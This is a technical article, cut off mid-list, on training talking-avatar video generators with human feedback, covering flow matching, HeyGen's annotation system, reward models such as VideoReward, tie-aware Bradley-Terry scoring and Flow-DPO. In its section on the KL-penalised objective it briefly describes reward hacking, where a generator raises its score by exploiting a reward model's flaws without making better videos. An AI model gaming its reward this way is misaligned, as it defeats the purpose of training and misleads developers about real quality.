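# Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Video Generators: Identity Fidelity and Realism in Talking Avatars

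## Video generators, talking avatars and learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a generative model on people's judgements of its output. It became widespread with language models, and developers of video generators have since adopted it. One application is the talking avatar, a generated video of a particular person speaking. The generator works from an audio track and reference footage, which can be images or video of the real person. Film studios and online courses use talking avatars, which also serve as virtual presenters. A good avatar has high identity fidelity, the degree to which the generated person is recognisable as the real one in looks and manner. It also has high realism, the degree to which the video could pass for a recording.

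*Avatar V* (2026), a technical report by the avatar company HeyGen, describes a commercial system with five training stages. The model trains on general video with text descriptions, then on speech and video together, then on clips that show the same person in different scenes. A fourth stage, distillation, makes the model more than ten times faster. The last stage uses human feedback, with rewards for identity fidelity, natural movement and picture quality. HeyGen tested only the finished system against its competitors, so the published results don't show how much the last stage contributed.

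### How a video generator works

Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) identify one dominant design in their survey of training methods, *Video Generation Models*. An encoder compresses the video, a neural network called a diffusion transformer works on the compressed version, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. Wan, an open model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, follows this design, and several avatar systems build on it.

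The encoder described in *Wan* (2025) shrinks a video fourfold in time and eightfold in both height and width. It stores 16 numbers at each remaining position, compared with three colour values per pixel in the original. A five-second clip of 81 frames at 1280 by 720 pixels contains about 224 million colour values, while its compressed version, the latent, contains about 4.8 million numbers. The transformer then groups neighbouring positions in this latent into 75,600 tokens. In attention, every token draws on information from every other, so the computation required grows with the square of the number of tokens. The model uses the text prompt through cross-attention, in which the video tokens draw on the encoded words.

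The transformer learns by flow matching. Training takes a clean latent $x_0$ and random noise $x_1$ of the same size and mixes them in a proportion $t$ between 0 and 1:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

At $t=0$ the mixture is the clean video and at $t=1$ it is pure noise. From the mixture, the value of $t$ and the inputs, the network predicts the velocity $v = x_1 - x_0$, the direction in which the mixture moves as noise increases. The loss, in the form given by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, is the squared error of that prediction, averaged over clips, noise samples and values of $t$:

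$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\|(x_1 - x_0) - v_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2$$

Some papers, including Wan's, write $x_0$ for the noise and $x_1$ for the video. For example, if a single clean value is 0.8, the noise is −0.4 and $t$ is 0.75, then the mixture is −0.1 and the velocity is −1.2. Subtracting 0.75 times the velocity from the mixture gives back 0.8.

Many clean videos could have produced the same noisy input, so the network cannot determine which one did. The prediction with the lowest loss is the average velocity over all of them, a standard result set out in *Improved Distributional Diffusion Models* (2026). When the input is mostly noise, that average does not point clearly to any one video. The sampler therefore works in small steps. It starts from pure noise, uses the network to predict a velocity, moves a short distance against it and repeats the process from the new point.

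$$x_{t-\Delta t} = x_t - \Delta t \; v_\theta(x_t, t)$$

Each such move is a denoising step. HeyGen's system takes 24 of them.

### How a face and a voice enter the model

The simplest talking-avatar generators take one portrait and a recording of speech. *PAGE* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds its system on Wan2.1. Two encoders turn the portrait into features, which the model attaches to the noisy latent as extra values. A pretrained speech model, wav2vec, converts the sound into one vector per video frame. Since the latent has roughly one frame for every four in the video, the system joins four neighbouring sound vectors into one, so that each latent frame lines up with the matching moment of speech. The model then takes in the sound through cross-attention, as it does with text.

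*VibeAvatar* (Wang, Li and Tang, 2026) uses a much lighter design. It separates the person's appearance from facial motion and generates only the motion, as a short list of numbers per frame, which a renderer applies to the portrait. The model makes ten seconds of video, 512 pixels across, in under ten seconds with about 3 GB of graphics memory.

One portrait contains little of what makes a person recognisable. It shows only one viewpoint, one kind of lighting and one expression, so the model has to fill in the rest, including how the person talks. HeyGen's *Avatar V* instead takes a whole video of the person as input, from a few seconds to several minutes long. Tokens of the new video attend to all tokens of the reference footage, while the reference tokens attend only among themselves. Computation therefore grows roughly in proportion to the length of the footage, rather than with its square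 as in ordinary attention. In the third training stage, the reference clips and the target clip show the same person in different scenes, so copying the background or lighting does not help, and the model has to learn what stays constant about the person.

HeyGen's *TAVR*, a smaller model with public code, takes a reference video, a still image of the target scene, a caption and the driving audio as inputs. It uses 20 frames of the reference video by default. Running it requires a graphics processor with at least 80 GB of memory.

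### What the training loss misses

The flow-matching loss gives every part of the frame the same weight. Suppose a mouth fills 64 by 32 pixels of an 896 by 480 frame, the size of TAVR's output. It covers 8 of the frame's 1,680 tokens, or just under 0.5%. If errors start out equal everywhere, doubling the squared error in the mouth raises the total loss by only about 0.5%, even though a viewer would notice the mouth at once.

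Several groups developing avatars have run into this problem. HeyGen's researchers say that lip shape, teeth, small changes of expression and gaze direction matter most but fill few pixels, and they blame the uniform loss for poor facial detail and lip synchronisation. *PAGE* makes the same argument about lips and fingertips. *MoCoTalk* (2026) also describes the loss on latents as weak supervision for mouth movement.

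One fix is to change what the training loss emphasises. PAGE gives the most weight to errors on the lips and in the gaps between fingers, somewhat less to errors on the eyes, nose, mouth and hands, and the least to errors in the background. MoCoTalk adds a loss that compares generated and real mouths through a lip-reading network, and HeyGen adds losses for identity, motion, synchronisation and perceived quality. These changes focus training on particular features, but they still reward agreement with recorded footage rather than with what people want to watch.

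That second gap would remain even if a generator minimised the flow-matching loss perfectly, because it would reproduce the distribution of its training videos, including the dull and blurred ones. Li and colleagues describe this as optimising the likelihood of data when the goal is usefulness to people. They note that pretrained models often favour static scenes and very small movements, because limited motion is less likely to produce visible errors. VibeAvatar points out that viewers of avatars also judge expressiveness and rhythm, for which standard training has no explicit signal, and human feedback is meant to supply one.

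### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback took its familiar form in language models. Liang, Fang and colleagues (2025) summarise it in three steps in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models*. First, people rank or compare several of the model's outputs. Next, a second network, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the original model so that its outputs earn higher predicted rewards. The early landmark was InstructGPT, which followed instructions better with 1.3 billion parameters than the original GPT-3 did with 175 billion.

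For a video generator, the raw material is the preference pair: two videos made from the same inputs, one of which an annotator has marked as better. The reward model gives each video a number $r$, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns two such numbers into a probability that people prefer video A to video B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose the reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.7. For this difference of 0.8, the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.449), or about 0.69, so the model predicts that about 69 of 100 annotators would choose A. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the annotator's choice. That loss is 0.37 if the annotator chose A and 1.17 if the annotator chose B, and the gradient on the two scores is a little over twice as large in the second case. Adding the same amount to both scores leaves the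 probability and the loss unchanged, so a score of 1.5 is meaningful only relative to another score.

With the reward model fixed, the last step looks for a generator $p_\theta$ that earns a high reward without moving far from where it began:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x_0, c)\,] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_0 \mid c)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0 \mid c)\big)$$

Here $c$ stands for the inputs, which are reference footage, audio and text. The distribution $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ comes from the reference model, a frozen copy of the generator from before preference training. The second term, the KL penalty, is zero when the trained model and the reference model produce the same distribution of videos, and it grows as they diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

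The objective has an exact solution, which Liu and colleagues use to derive one of their training methods. The ideal generator's probability for each video is the starting model's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. If one video's reward is a point higher than another's, its probability relative to the other is multiplied by about 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1 and by about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1. In the ideal case, this training only reweights what the starting model could already produce, so it can't add a mannerism that the model never generates. A small $\beta$ also makes the generator follow the reward model closely, including its errors. This encourages reward hacking, in which the generator raises its score by exploiting the reward model's flaws without making better videos.

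### What changes for video

The formulas carry over to video, but several things that are easy with text become hard.

The probability of an output is harder to compute for a flow-matching video generator than for a language model. A language model assigns a probability to each successive word or word fragment, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. A flow-matching generator outputs velocities, and Li and colleagues describe the likelihood of its finished video as generally intractable. Researchers work around this by treating each denoising step as a separate action with its own probability, or by using the denoising error as a substitute. Both main families of methods depend on such workarounds. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, while group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several videos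 per input and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

Each sample also takes a lot of computation. *TurboDiffusion* (2025) reports that the unmodified Wan2.1 model with 14 billion parameters needed 4,767 seconds on one RTX 5090 graphics card to make a five-second clip. Acceleration cut that to 24 seconds. By November 2026, *JetDiffusion* (2026) had cut the time to about 12 seconds for a 77-frame clip at slightly higher resolution, using only three denoising steps. Preference training needs thousands of such clips. *Routing Policy Optimization for Online Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured two standard GRPO methods on Wan2.2. Each generated 512 videos per training step, or 25,600 over fifty steps, which took between 93 and 102 GPU-hours. Longer runs on large models take far more computing time. In *Flash-GRPO*, He, Fu and colleagues (2026) put a typical experiment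 with 14 billion parameters at hundreds of GPU-days. To reduce the computation, developers often train only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, and keep the main model fixed.

Video quality has several aspects, which need not improve together. Liu and colleagues had annotators compare videos separately on picture quality, motion quality and agreement with the text. When a video shows a face, likeness, lip synchronisation and natural expression also matter. *Aligning Human Sense* (2026) criticises reward models that combine all these aspects into one score, because this hides the trade-offs between them. A video with a sharp picture and stiff movement can get the same score as one with a blurry picture and fluid movement.

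Finally, a program can't verify a talking avatar the way it can check a sum or run code against tests. No test settles, for example, whether a smile belongs to a particular person. Developers therefore rely on proxy scores, automatic measures that stand in for human judgement. Three of these are common in the field, and HeyGen's evaluation reports all three for both real recordings and generated videos.

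- **Face similarity** compares faces through ArcFace, a face-recognition network that turns a face into a list of numbers, and equals the cosine of the angle between the lists for the generated and the real face. A value of 1 means that the lists point in the same direction, though real recordings of the right person averaged only 0.861 against the reference image.
- **Sync-C** is the confidence of SyncNet, a network that compares lip movements with sound, that the two match. Higher is better, and real recordings scored 7.93.
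- **Q-Align** is a vision-language model that rates the picture quality of frames on a scale fitted to human ratings. Real recordings scored 4.75, and because the model looks at frames one at a time, the score carries no information about movement.

In the same comparison of 36 test cases, HeyGen's own system scored 8.97 on Sync-C and 4.85 on Q-Align, higher than the real recordings on both. But when annotators saw its videos beside the real recordings, they picked out the real one 77.8 per cent of the time.

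## What annotators judge and how their answers become a score

A preference label records one annotator's answer to one question about two videos made from the same inputs. It has five parts:

$$(c,\; x^A,\; x^B,\; d,\; y), \qquad y \in \{A \succ B,\ \text{tie},\ B \succ A\}$$

Here $c$ stands for the inputs, $x^A$ and $x^B$ for the videos, $d$ for the question and $y$ for the answer. For a talking avatar, $c$ might be a portrait and ten seconds of speech, and the question might be which video looks more like the person in the portrait. The answer $A \succ B$ means only that the annotator thought A looked more like the person, and both videos could still be poor likenesses. The same annotator might choose B when asked about the lips, so a label is hard to interpret without its question.

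### Four ways of asking

A pairwise choice is one of four common formats. The annotator sees both videos, so even small differences can decide the answer. The label doesn't record how large the difference was or whether either video was good. The number of possible pairs also grows quickly, with ten videos making 45 pairs.

A rating places a single video on a scale, usually from 1 to 5. Unlike a comparison, it records how good the video seemed, and ten videos need only ten answers. But a five-point scale is coarse, so two clips of the same avatar may both earn a 4 even though most people would prefer one of them. Annotators also differ in strictness, so one may give a 3 to a video that another would give a 4.

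In a ranking, the annotator puts several videos in order. Ranking five videos gives ten pairwise comparisons that can't contradict each other, whereas an annotator who judges pairs separately may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A ranking requires the annotator to keep several clips in mind and, like a pairwise choice, doesn't record how much better one video is than another.

A yes/no question covers a single property, such as whether the teeth keep their shape throughout. Annotators can answer it quickly, and the answer points to a specific fault. However, it doesn't record severity, so a flicker in one frame counts the same as a mouth that dissolves. Faults that no question covers aren't recorded at all.

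Developers can turn ratings and rankings into pairwise choices, except where two ratings are equal. The reverse doesn't work as well, because no number of pairwise choices can establish whether the winning video was good enough to publish.

Two reward models from 2024 used formats other than comparison. As Liu and colleagues describe them, VideoScore learned to reproduce human ratings, while VisionReward answered 64 yes/no questions about each video and took a weighted sum of the answers. Coarse answers can result in the same score for videos of different quality. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on pairs in which one video was deliberately made worse in one specific way. VisionReward gave both videos the same score in 21% of pairs. LiFT, another 2024 model, rates videos from 1 to 3 and tied on 61%. Human raters saw the intended difference in 96% of the pairs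 they checked.

### HeyGen's annotation system

HeyGen's annotators use several of these formats. *Avatar V*, published in April 2026, describes a platform that supports more than 100 freelancers working at the same time in several regions. They have five kinds of task:

- They rate clips for visual quality, facial naturalness, lip-sync accuracy and smoothness of motion. These ratings serve as the standard for automatic quality models.
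- They compare generated videos on identity preservation, expression naturalness and audio-visual synchronisation. Their answers supply training data for DPO and for the reward models behind GRPO.
- They look for faults that automatic filters miss, such as a face that gradually stops resembling the person, deformed teeth, glitches where something passes in front of the face, or eyes that blink unevenly.
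- They compare new versions of the model with each other and with competitors' systems, without knowing which is which. HeyGen uses the win rates when deciding what to improve and release.
- They label clips by gaze direction, emotion, type of gesture and speaking style, so that the generator can learn to control these features.

The freelancers form the first of three tiers and must pass calibration exercises before they start. Reviewers in the second tier check random samples of the work and settle disagreements. Task designers in the third tier write the guidelines and revise the tasks as results come in.

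Freelancers receive base pay plus a bonus that depends on how often they agree with the reviewers. A leaderboard tracks accuracy and consistency. Top performers get first access to better-paid tasks, while those who fall below a threshold repeat the calibration exercises. HeyGen reports that this system keeps agreement between annotators above 85% on every type of task.

### Agreement and honest disagreement

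*Avatar V* gives no formula for the 85%, which makes the figure hard to interpret. If a task has two equally common answers, two people who choose at random agree half the time, so 85% is well above chance. But 85% may not be well above chance when annotators are looking for rare faults. If two annotators each flag a random 5% of clips, they agree on 90.5% ($0.95^2 + 0.05^2$), nearly always because neither flagged the clip.

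Agreement also depends on how different the videos are. When Li, He and colleagues asked people to compare three versions of one generator, any two rounds of annotation agreed on only 59.4% of pairs. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.18. Yet choices within each round were consistent, with only 2% of the sets of three videos producing a circle of preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A), compared with 25% for random choices. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from differences in taste or emphasis rather than carelessness.

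A bonus for agreeing with the reviewer can hide such differences, because it gives annotators a reason to report what they think the reviewer will see. An annotator who finds video A more natural but expects the reviewer to choose B risks losing the bonus by answering honestly. Because reviewers check answers at random, this incentive applies to every answer.

The bonus also affects the reward model's scores. If 60 of 100 people prefer A, the Bradley-Terry formula fits a score difference of $\ln(60/40)$, or about 0.41. If the bonus raises that number to 90, the difference becomes about 2.2. In the ideal solution from the previous section, with $\beta = 1$, a difference of 0.41 multiplies A's probability relative to B's by 1.5, and a difference of 2.2 multiplies it by 9. The generator would then move much further towards A, even though people's preferences had not changed.

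HeyGen still has good reason to check its annotators. Without audits, someone who clicks at random would earn as much as someone who watches carefully. Some questions, such as whether teeth are deformed, also usually have a right answer to check against. The danger is greatest for expression naturalness, where two careful people can read the same smile differently. *Avatar V* doesn't compare these annotators with others who work without the bonus, so how much the bonus changes answers is unknown.

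Training a reward model on a single final label discards information about whether annotators disagreed. Liu and colleagues had three people judge each sample and sent disagreements to a further reviewer, whose decision became the label. Developers could instead keep the individual votes and train the reward model to predict their proportions. A two-to-one vote would then correspond to a score difference of about 0.69.

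### The VideoReward dataset

In January 2025, Liu and colleagues published a dataset of video comparisons and VideoReward, a reward model trained on it. They gathered prompts from the internet in eight categories, including people, animals, food and vehicles. After expanding the prompts with GPT-4o and removing repetitive or unsafe ones, they kept 16,000. Twelve text-to-video generators produced 108,000 videos from these prompts, each three to six seconds long. The team paired videos that different generators made from the same prompt, which gave 182,000 comparisons.

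The generators came out between June 2023 and September 2024. The six newest account for about 82% of the video appearances in the comparisons, but even those six are old by the standards of late 2026.

Professional annotators compared each pair on three dimensions and could declare a tie on any of them:

- Visual quality covers what a still frame can show, including clarity, detail, plausibility and aesthetic appeal.
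- Motion quality covers stability, smoothness and physical plausibility. The guidelines also favour clear movement over still scenes.
- Text alignment covers how well the subject, action, setting, style and camera movement match the prompt.

The same annotators rated each video from 1 to 5, which later allowed a direct test of ratings against comparisons. The team set aside 13,000 comparisons for validation, with prompts not used in training.

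None of the three dimensions concerns a particular person. The model's instructions mention faces mainly as an example of natural motion, where blinking and mouth movements should look appropriate. VideoReward receives a video and a prompt, but no reference footage or sound. It therefore can't judge identity fidelity or lip synchronisation, and an avatar developer would need other scores for both.

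### Why comparisons beat ratings

VideoReward starts from Qwen2-VL-2B, a vision-language model with about two billion parameters. It looks at two frames per second of video, and a small added layer turns the network's internal features into scores. Liu and colleagues trained one version on the ratings and another on the comparisons. For a video with human rating $z$, the first version minimises the squared error:

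$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \mathbb{E}\,(r(x_0, c) - z)^2$$

The second uses the Bradley-Terry loss introduced in the previous section. Both versions improved as the team added training data, but the one trained on comparisons remained more accurate throughout. On the team's main benchmark, it reached 72.6% overall accuracy, against 70.2% for the version trained on ratings. The gap was largest for motion quality (73.5% against 65.6%) and under one percentage point for text alignment.

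Liu and colleagues attribute the advantage of comparisons to small differences that ratings don't capture. If an annotator gives two videos a 4, the model minimizes squared error by scoring both as 4, even if the annotator would choose one of them every time. A comparison records that choice, and training on it pushes the two scores apart. Comparisons also cancel out an annotator's general strictness, which lowers both ratings but doesn't change their order.

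The test somewhat favours comparisons, because it measures how well a model predicts choices and only one version was trained on choices. But it matches how preference training uses the scores, since methods such as Flow-DPO, explained in the next section, require a judgment of which of two videos is better.

Comparisons still don't measure how much better one video is than the other. *RewardVerse* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines comparisons with ratings. Its reward model learns to score the preferred video higher, and an additional loss penalises the model when the gap between its scores differs from the gap between the human ratings. If people rated the videos 4.5 and 3, the model should learn a gap of about 1.5.

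### How ties enter the formula

The plain Bradley-Terry formula doesn't allow for ties. Liu and colleagues found that a model trained with it often gave clearly different scores to videos that annotators considered equal. Reinforcement learning on such scores would optimize a generator for differences that people don't see.

They replaced the formula with a version from 1967 that has three outcomes. It adds a number $\theta$, greater than 1, that controls how readily the model predicts a tie:

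$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + \theta e^{r_B}}, \qquad P(B \succ A) = \frac{e^{r_B}}{\theta e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\theta^2 - 1)\,e^{r_A} e^{r_B}}{(e^{r_A} + \theta e^{r_B})(\theta e^{r_A} + e^{r_B})}$$

The paper puts $\theta$ on the wrong term in the denominator for $A \succ B$. In the form given here, the three probabilities add up to one. Setting $\theta = 1$ removes ties and recovers the original formula.

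Liu and colleagues set $\theta = 5$. Take the scores from the earlier example, 1.5 for A and 0.7 for B. Only the difference of 0.8 matters, and $e^{0.8}$ is about 2.23:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{2.23}{2.23 + 5} \approx 0.31, \qquad P(B \succ A) = \frac{1}{5 \times 2.23 + 1} \approx 0.08$$

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{24 \times 2.23}{(2.23 + 5)(5 \times 2.23 + 1)} \approx 0.61$$

The plain formula gave A a 69% chance of winning. With ties allowed, the most likely answer is that the annotator sees no clear difference. When the scores are equal, the probability of a tie is two thirds. A win for A becomes more likely than a tie only when the gap exceeds about 1.5.

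Training again minimises the negative logarithm of the probability of the annotator's answer. For a tie, this loss is 0.41 when the two scores are equal, 0.50 when they differ by 0.8 and 1.66 when they differ by 3, so training on ties pulls the scores together. Training on clear wins pushes them apart. In Liu and colleagues' validation data, the new formula gave tied pairs score differences near zero and kept large differences for clear wins.

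Accuracy with ties counted rose from 52.3% to 60.5% for visual quality and from 59.4% to 64.6% for motion quality. It rose by less than a percentage point for both text alignment and the overall score.

### Why the quality scores come before the prompt

VideoReward processes its input in order, and each position can use information only from earlier positions. Many reward models compute all their scores from the last position, after both the video and the prompt. The same video can then get a different visual-quality score if its prompt changes, a problem Liu and colleagues call context leakage.

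To avoid prompt bias, Liu and colleagues insert separate markers where the model produces each score. The markers for visual quality and motion quality come after the video but before the prompt, so the prompt can't influence those scores. The marker for text alignment comes after the prompt, because that score depends on both the video and the prompt.

The change hardly affected overall accuracy, which went from 73.4% to 73.6% with ties excluded. Accuracy on motion quality rose by 2.3 points and accuracy on visual quality fell by 0.7. The clearer benefit is that a generator can't raise its visual-quality score merely by matching the prompt better.

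### How accurate are the scores?

Liu and colleagues tested VideoReward on VideoGen-RewardBench, a set of 26,457 comparisons they built for this purpose. Its 4,923 videos come from twelve generators and 420 prompts. When annotators preferred one video, VideoReward gave that video the higher overall score 73.6% of the time. Accuracy was 75.7% for visual quality, 74.7% for motion quality and 72.2% for text alignment.

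With ties included, overall accuracy was 61.3%, compared with 41.9% for random scores. The 61.3% is somewhat inflated, because the method tries every threshold for calling two scores equal and keeps the one that gives the highest accuracy.

Later tests gave similar results for VideoReward. *VideoScore2* (2025) reports 73.7%, and Li, He and colleagues measured 73.2%. They also tested newer models, including two UnifiedReward models, which handle both images and video. The table gives overall accuracy with ties excluded.

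| What makes the prediction | Measured by Liu and colleagues | Measured by Li, He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| VideoScore (2024) | 50.2% | 61.1% |
| LiFT (2024) | 57.3% | 56.8% |
| VisionReward (2024) | 67.6% | 69.0% |
| VideoReward | 73.6% | 73.2% |
| VideoScore2 | not tested | 67.7% |
| UnifiedReward-Flex-9B | not tested | 74.5% |
| UnifiedReward-2.0-8B | not tested | 77.5% |
| The names of the two generators | not tested | 77.4% |

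For the last row, Li, He and colleagues predicted that, in each pair of generators, the one people had preferred more often in the rest of the data would win again. This method doesn't use the videos themselves, yet it nearly matches the best reward model. It works because the generators differ widely in quality. Kling 1.5 won 80.9% of its comparisons, while EasyAnimate v4 won 16.8%.

A reward model can therefore do well on the benchmark by recognising the style of a strong generator, which helps little in preference training because the competing videos usually come from the same generator. Li, He and colleagues also tested whether reward models detect the order of events by cutting videos into six segments and shuffling them, leaving every frame intact. People identified the original every time, VideoReward did so in 60.8% of pairs, and six of the nine reward models were at or below the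 50% expected by chance. This weakness is especially serious for talking avatars because speech depends on the order of mouth shapes.

It is also unclear how fair the benchmark is to VideoReward's competitors. Tang and colleagues, like Li, He and colleagues, describe it as VideoReward's own training data. Liu and colleagues, however, report that they annotated pairs of videos from VideoGen-Eval, a collection published by other researchers, and produced the training videos themselves. Even if the two sets share no videos, VideoReward may have an advantage because the same team defined the questions for both.

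Some newer reward models write out their reasoning before they give a score. *VR-Thinker* (2025) reasons with images as well as text and handles more frames than a fixed input limit allows. It reports average gains of up to 11.4% over earlier models. Such models can be harder to train. *Think, then Score* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that training fluctuated when the model produced its reasoning and score in one sequence and learned both through GRPO. The Bradley-Terry loss converged smoothly, so their model reasons first and then learns the score with that loss. Other groups test reward models on their own data. *SoliReward* (2025), for example, reports 78.5% for physical plausibility and body deformities on held-out examples.

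General vision-language models can also rate videos, but they tend to use only the top of the scale. When Tang and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to rate 240 videos from 1 to 5, the average was 4.75, and the model gave the two videos different scores in only 58 of 240 pairs. The team got finer scores by averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. If the model gives 4 a probability of 0.7 and 5 a probability of 0.3, the score is 4.3. With this method, the two videos got different scores in 239 pairs.

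RewardVerse combines this method with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that the model generates from the prompt before it receives the video. After training on only 480 pairs, it reached 66.0% for visual quality and 62.3% for text alignment on VideoGen-RewardBench, about ten points below VideoReward on each.

### Separating a face from its expression

Asking raters about each quality separately doesn't guarantee that they judge each one independently. In an experiment by Li, He and colleagues, poor motion lowered raters' opinion of the picture. The researchers kept a few frames of a video and regenerated the movement between them, which made the motion worse but left individual frames about as good as before. When raters judged the visual quality of the whole videos, they preferred the original in 17 of the 20 pairs where they had a preference. When they compared single frames from the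 corresponding pairs, they preferred the original in none of 17.

In *Facial Expression Generation Aligned with Human Preference for Natural Dyadic Interaction* (March 2026), Chen, Gao and colleagues argue that raters similarly confuse how realistic or appealing a face looks with how good its expression is. They start from this claim and don't test it. A suitable test would show people the same expression on different faces and check whether their ratings changed. The confusion between motion and picture quality makes the claim plausible, but doesn't establish it for expressions.

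They solve this by removing the differences in appearance. Their system generates a listener's reactions to a speaker, such as a smile at good news. It outputs parameters for FLAME, a 3D model of the human face that represents shape, expression and head pose separately. The team keeps the shape fixed and renders only the changes in expression and pose. Every candidate has the same face, so annotators can't favour an expression for a prettier face or sharper skin texture.

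For each speaker clip, the system generates four reactions, and the team adds the real listener's reaction, rendered in the same way. Annotators rate all five for empathy, appropriateness, engagement and naturalness. A weighted sum turns the four ratings into one score:

$$r = \alpha_{\text{emp}} E + \alpha_{\text{app}} A + \alpha_{\text{eng}} G + \alpha_{\text{nat}} N, \qquad \sum \alpha = 1$$

The team uses the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring reactions as a preference pair for DPO and discards the other three. This gives a clear contrast but uses only one of the ten possible pairs, losing the finer distinctions among the middle reactions. The summed score can also hide trade-offs: with equal weights, four ratings of 4 count the same as 5, 5, 5 and 1. If the real reaction often scores highest, much of the training teaches the model to prefer recordings to generated motion.

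In a study with 25 participants, the average rating for appropriateness rose from 3.2 to 4.5 out of 5 after preference training, and the average rating for naturalness rose from 3.3 to 4.5. When the team assigned preferences at random instead of using the real labels, the error in the listener's emotion was about three and a half times as large. Preference training also moved the generated expressions slightly further from the recorded ones on two of the study's distance measures, which is reasonable if several reactions to the same remark can be appropriate.

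A fixed face removes the distraction of appearance, but its drawback for talking avatars is that it also removes the skin, teeth and facial proportions that help make a smile recognisable as a particular person's. Annotators can therefore judge whether a smile suits the conversation, but not whether it suits the person. HeyGen asks annotators about identity and expression separately, but they compare finished videos, so an attractive or sharply rendered face could still influence both answers.

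To separate properties, Li, He and colleagues change one property of a video and label the original as better. They trained a reward model on 160,000 such pairs, with no human preference labels. It scored 71.5% on VideoGen-RewardBench, slightly below VideoReward. But when they trained the same Wan2.2 generator with each reward model, annotators preferred the video from the generator trained with their reward model over the one trained with VideoReward in 56.2% of 240 judgements.

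## Training on pairs of preferred and rejected videos

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a generator directly on preference pairs. It makes the preferred video more probable and the rejected one less probable, relative to the frozen starting model. Both videos exist before training begins, so training doesn't spend computation on generating new ones.

### From a reward to a loss on pairs

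DPO begins with the ideal solution to the KL-penalised objective from the first section, written here as $p^*$:

$$p^*(x_0 \mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\; p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0 \mid c)\; e^{r(x_0, c)/\beta}$$

The rescaling factor $Z(c)$ depends on the inputs $c$ but not on any single video. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives:

$$r(x_0, c) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(x_0 \mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0 \mid c)} + \beta \log Z(c)$$

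An ideal generator therefore implies a reward. The more it has raised a video's probability above the starting model's, the higher the reward that would explain the change. DPO treats the generator in training, $p_\theta$, as if it were ideal and puts this implied reward into the Bradley-Terry formula. Write $x^w$ for the preferred video (the winner) and $x^l$ for the rejected one (the loser). They share the same inputs, so the terms with $Z(c)$ cancel:

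$$P(x^w \succ x^l) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x^w \mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w \mid c)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x^l \mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l \mid c)}\right)$$

Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability. Suppose $\beta$ is 1, and the generator gives the preferred video twice the probability that the starting model gave it, and the rejected video half the probability that the starting model gave it. The formula then gives a probability of 0.8, and the loss is 0.22.

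### Replacing likelihoods with denoising errors

The formula requires the probability of a finished video. *FlowCPO* (Han, Liao et al., 2026) explains that computing it exactly means solving the whole equation that turns noise into video, which takes too much computation to repeat throughout training. Diffusion-DPO, a 2023 method for image generators, introduced an approximation that later video methods adopted.

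Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-SDPO*, set out how it works. In a diffusion model, each denoising step draws its result from a Gaussian distribution, and the network's prediction determines the centre. The log-probability of a Gaussian falls with the squared distance from that centre. If the trained model and the starting model use Gaussians of the same width, the log-ratio of their probabilities becomes a difference between two squared errors:

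$$\log \frac{p_\theta(\text{step})}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{step})} \;\propto\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\|^2$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise in the image, and $\epsilon_\theta$ and $\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the two models' predictions of it. The result is positive when the trained model predicts the noise better than the starting model does. Training adds noise to the finished image at a random level and compares the two predictions there, without running the whole chain. Averaged over noise levels, the errors relate to a lower bound on the log-likelihood, so they are an inexact proxy for the image's probability.

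A flow-matching generator predicts velocity instead of noise, and the two are easy to convert. Since $x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$ and $v = x_1 - x_0$, the noise equals $x_t + (1-t)\,v$. The network already has $x_t$, so any error in its velocity produces an error $(1-t)$ times as large in the noise. Squaring gives a factor of $(1-t)^2$. Liu and colleagues made this substitution and obtained the Flow-DPO loss:

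$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\!\left(-\frac{\beta_t}{2}\Big[(e^w_\theta - e^w_{\mathrm{ref}}) - (e^l_\theta - e^l_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big]\right), \qquad \beta_t = \beta(1-t)^2$$

Each $e$ is a squared velocity error. For example, $e^w_\theta = \|v^w - v_\theta(x^w_t, t)\|^2$ is the trained model's error on the preferred video. At each training step, the method draws one value of $t$ and one sample of noise, mixes the noise into both videos, and runs each noisy video through both networks.

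### What the four errors do

- $e^w_\theta$ is the trained model's error on the preferred video. Reducing it reduces the loss, so training pulls the generator towards this video.
- $e^w_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model's error on the preferred video. It provides a baseline, so a video that was easy to predict from the outset earns no credit.
- $e^l_\theta$ is the trained model's error on the rejected video. Increasing it reduces the loss, so training pushes the generator away from this video.
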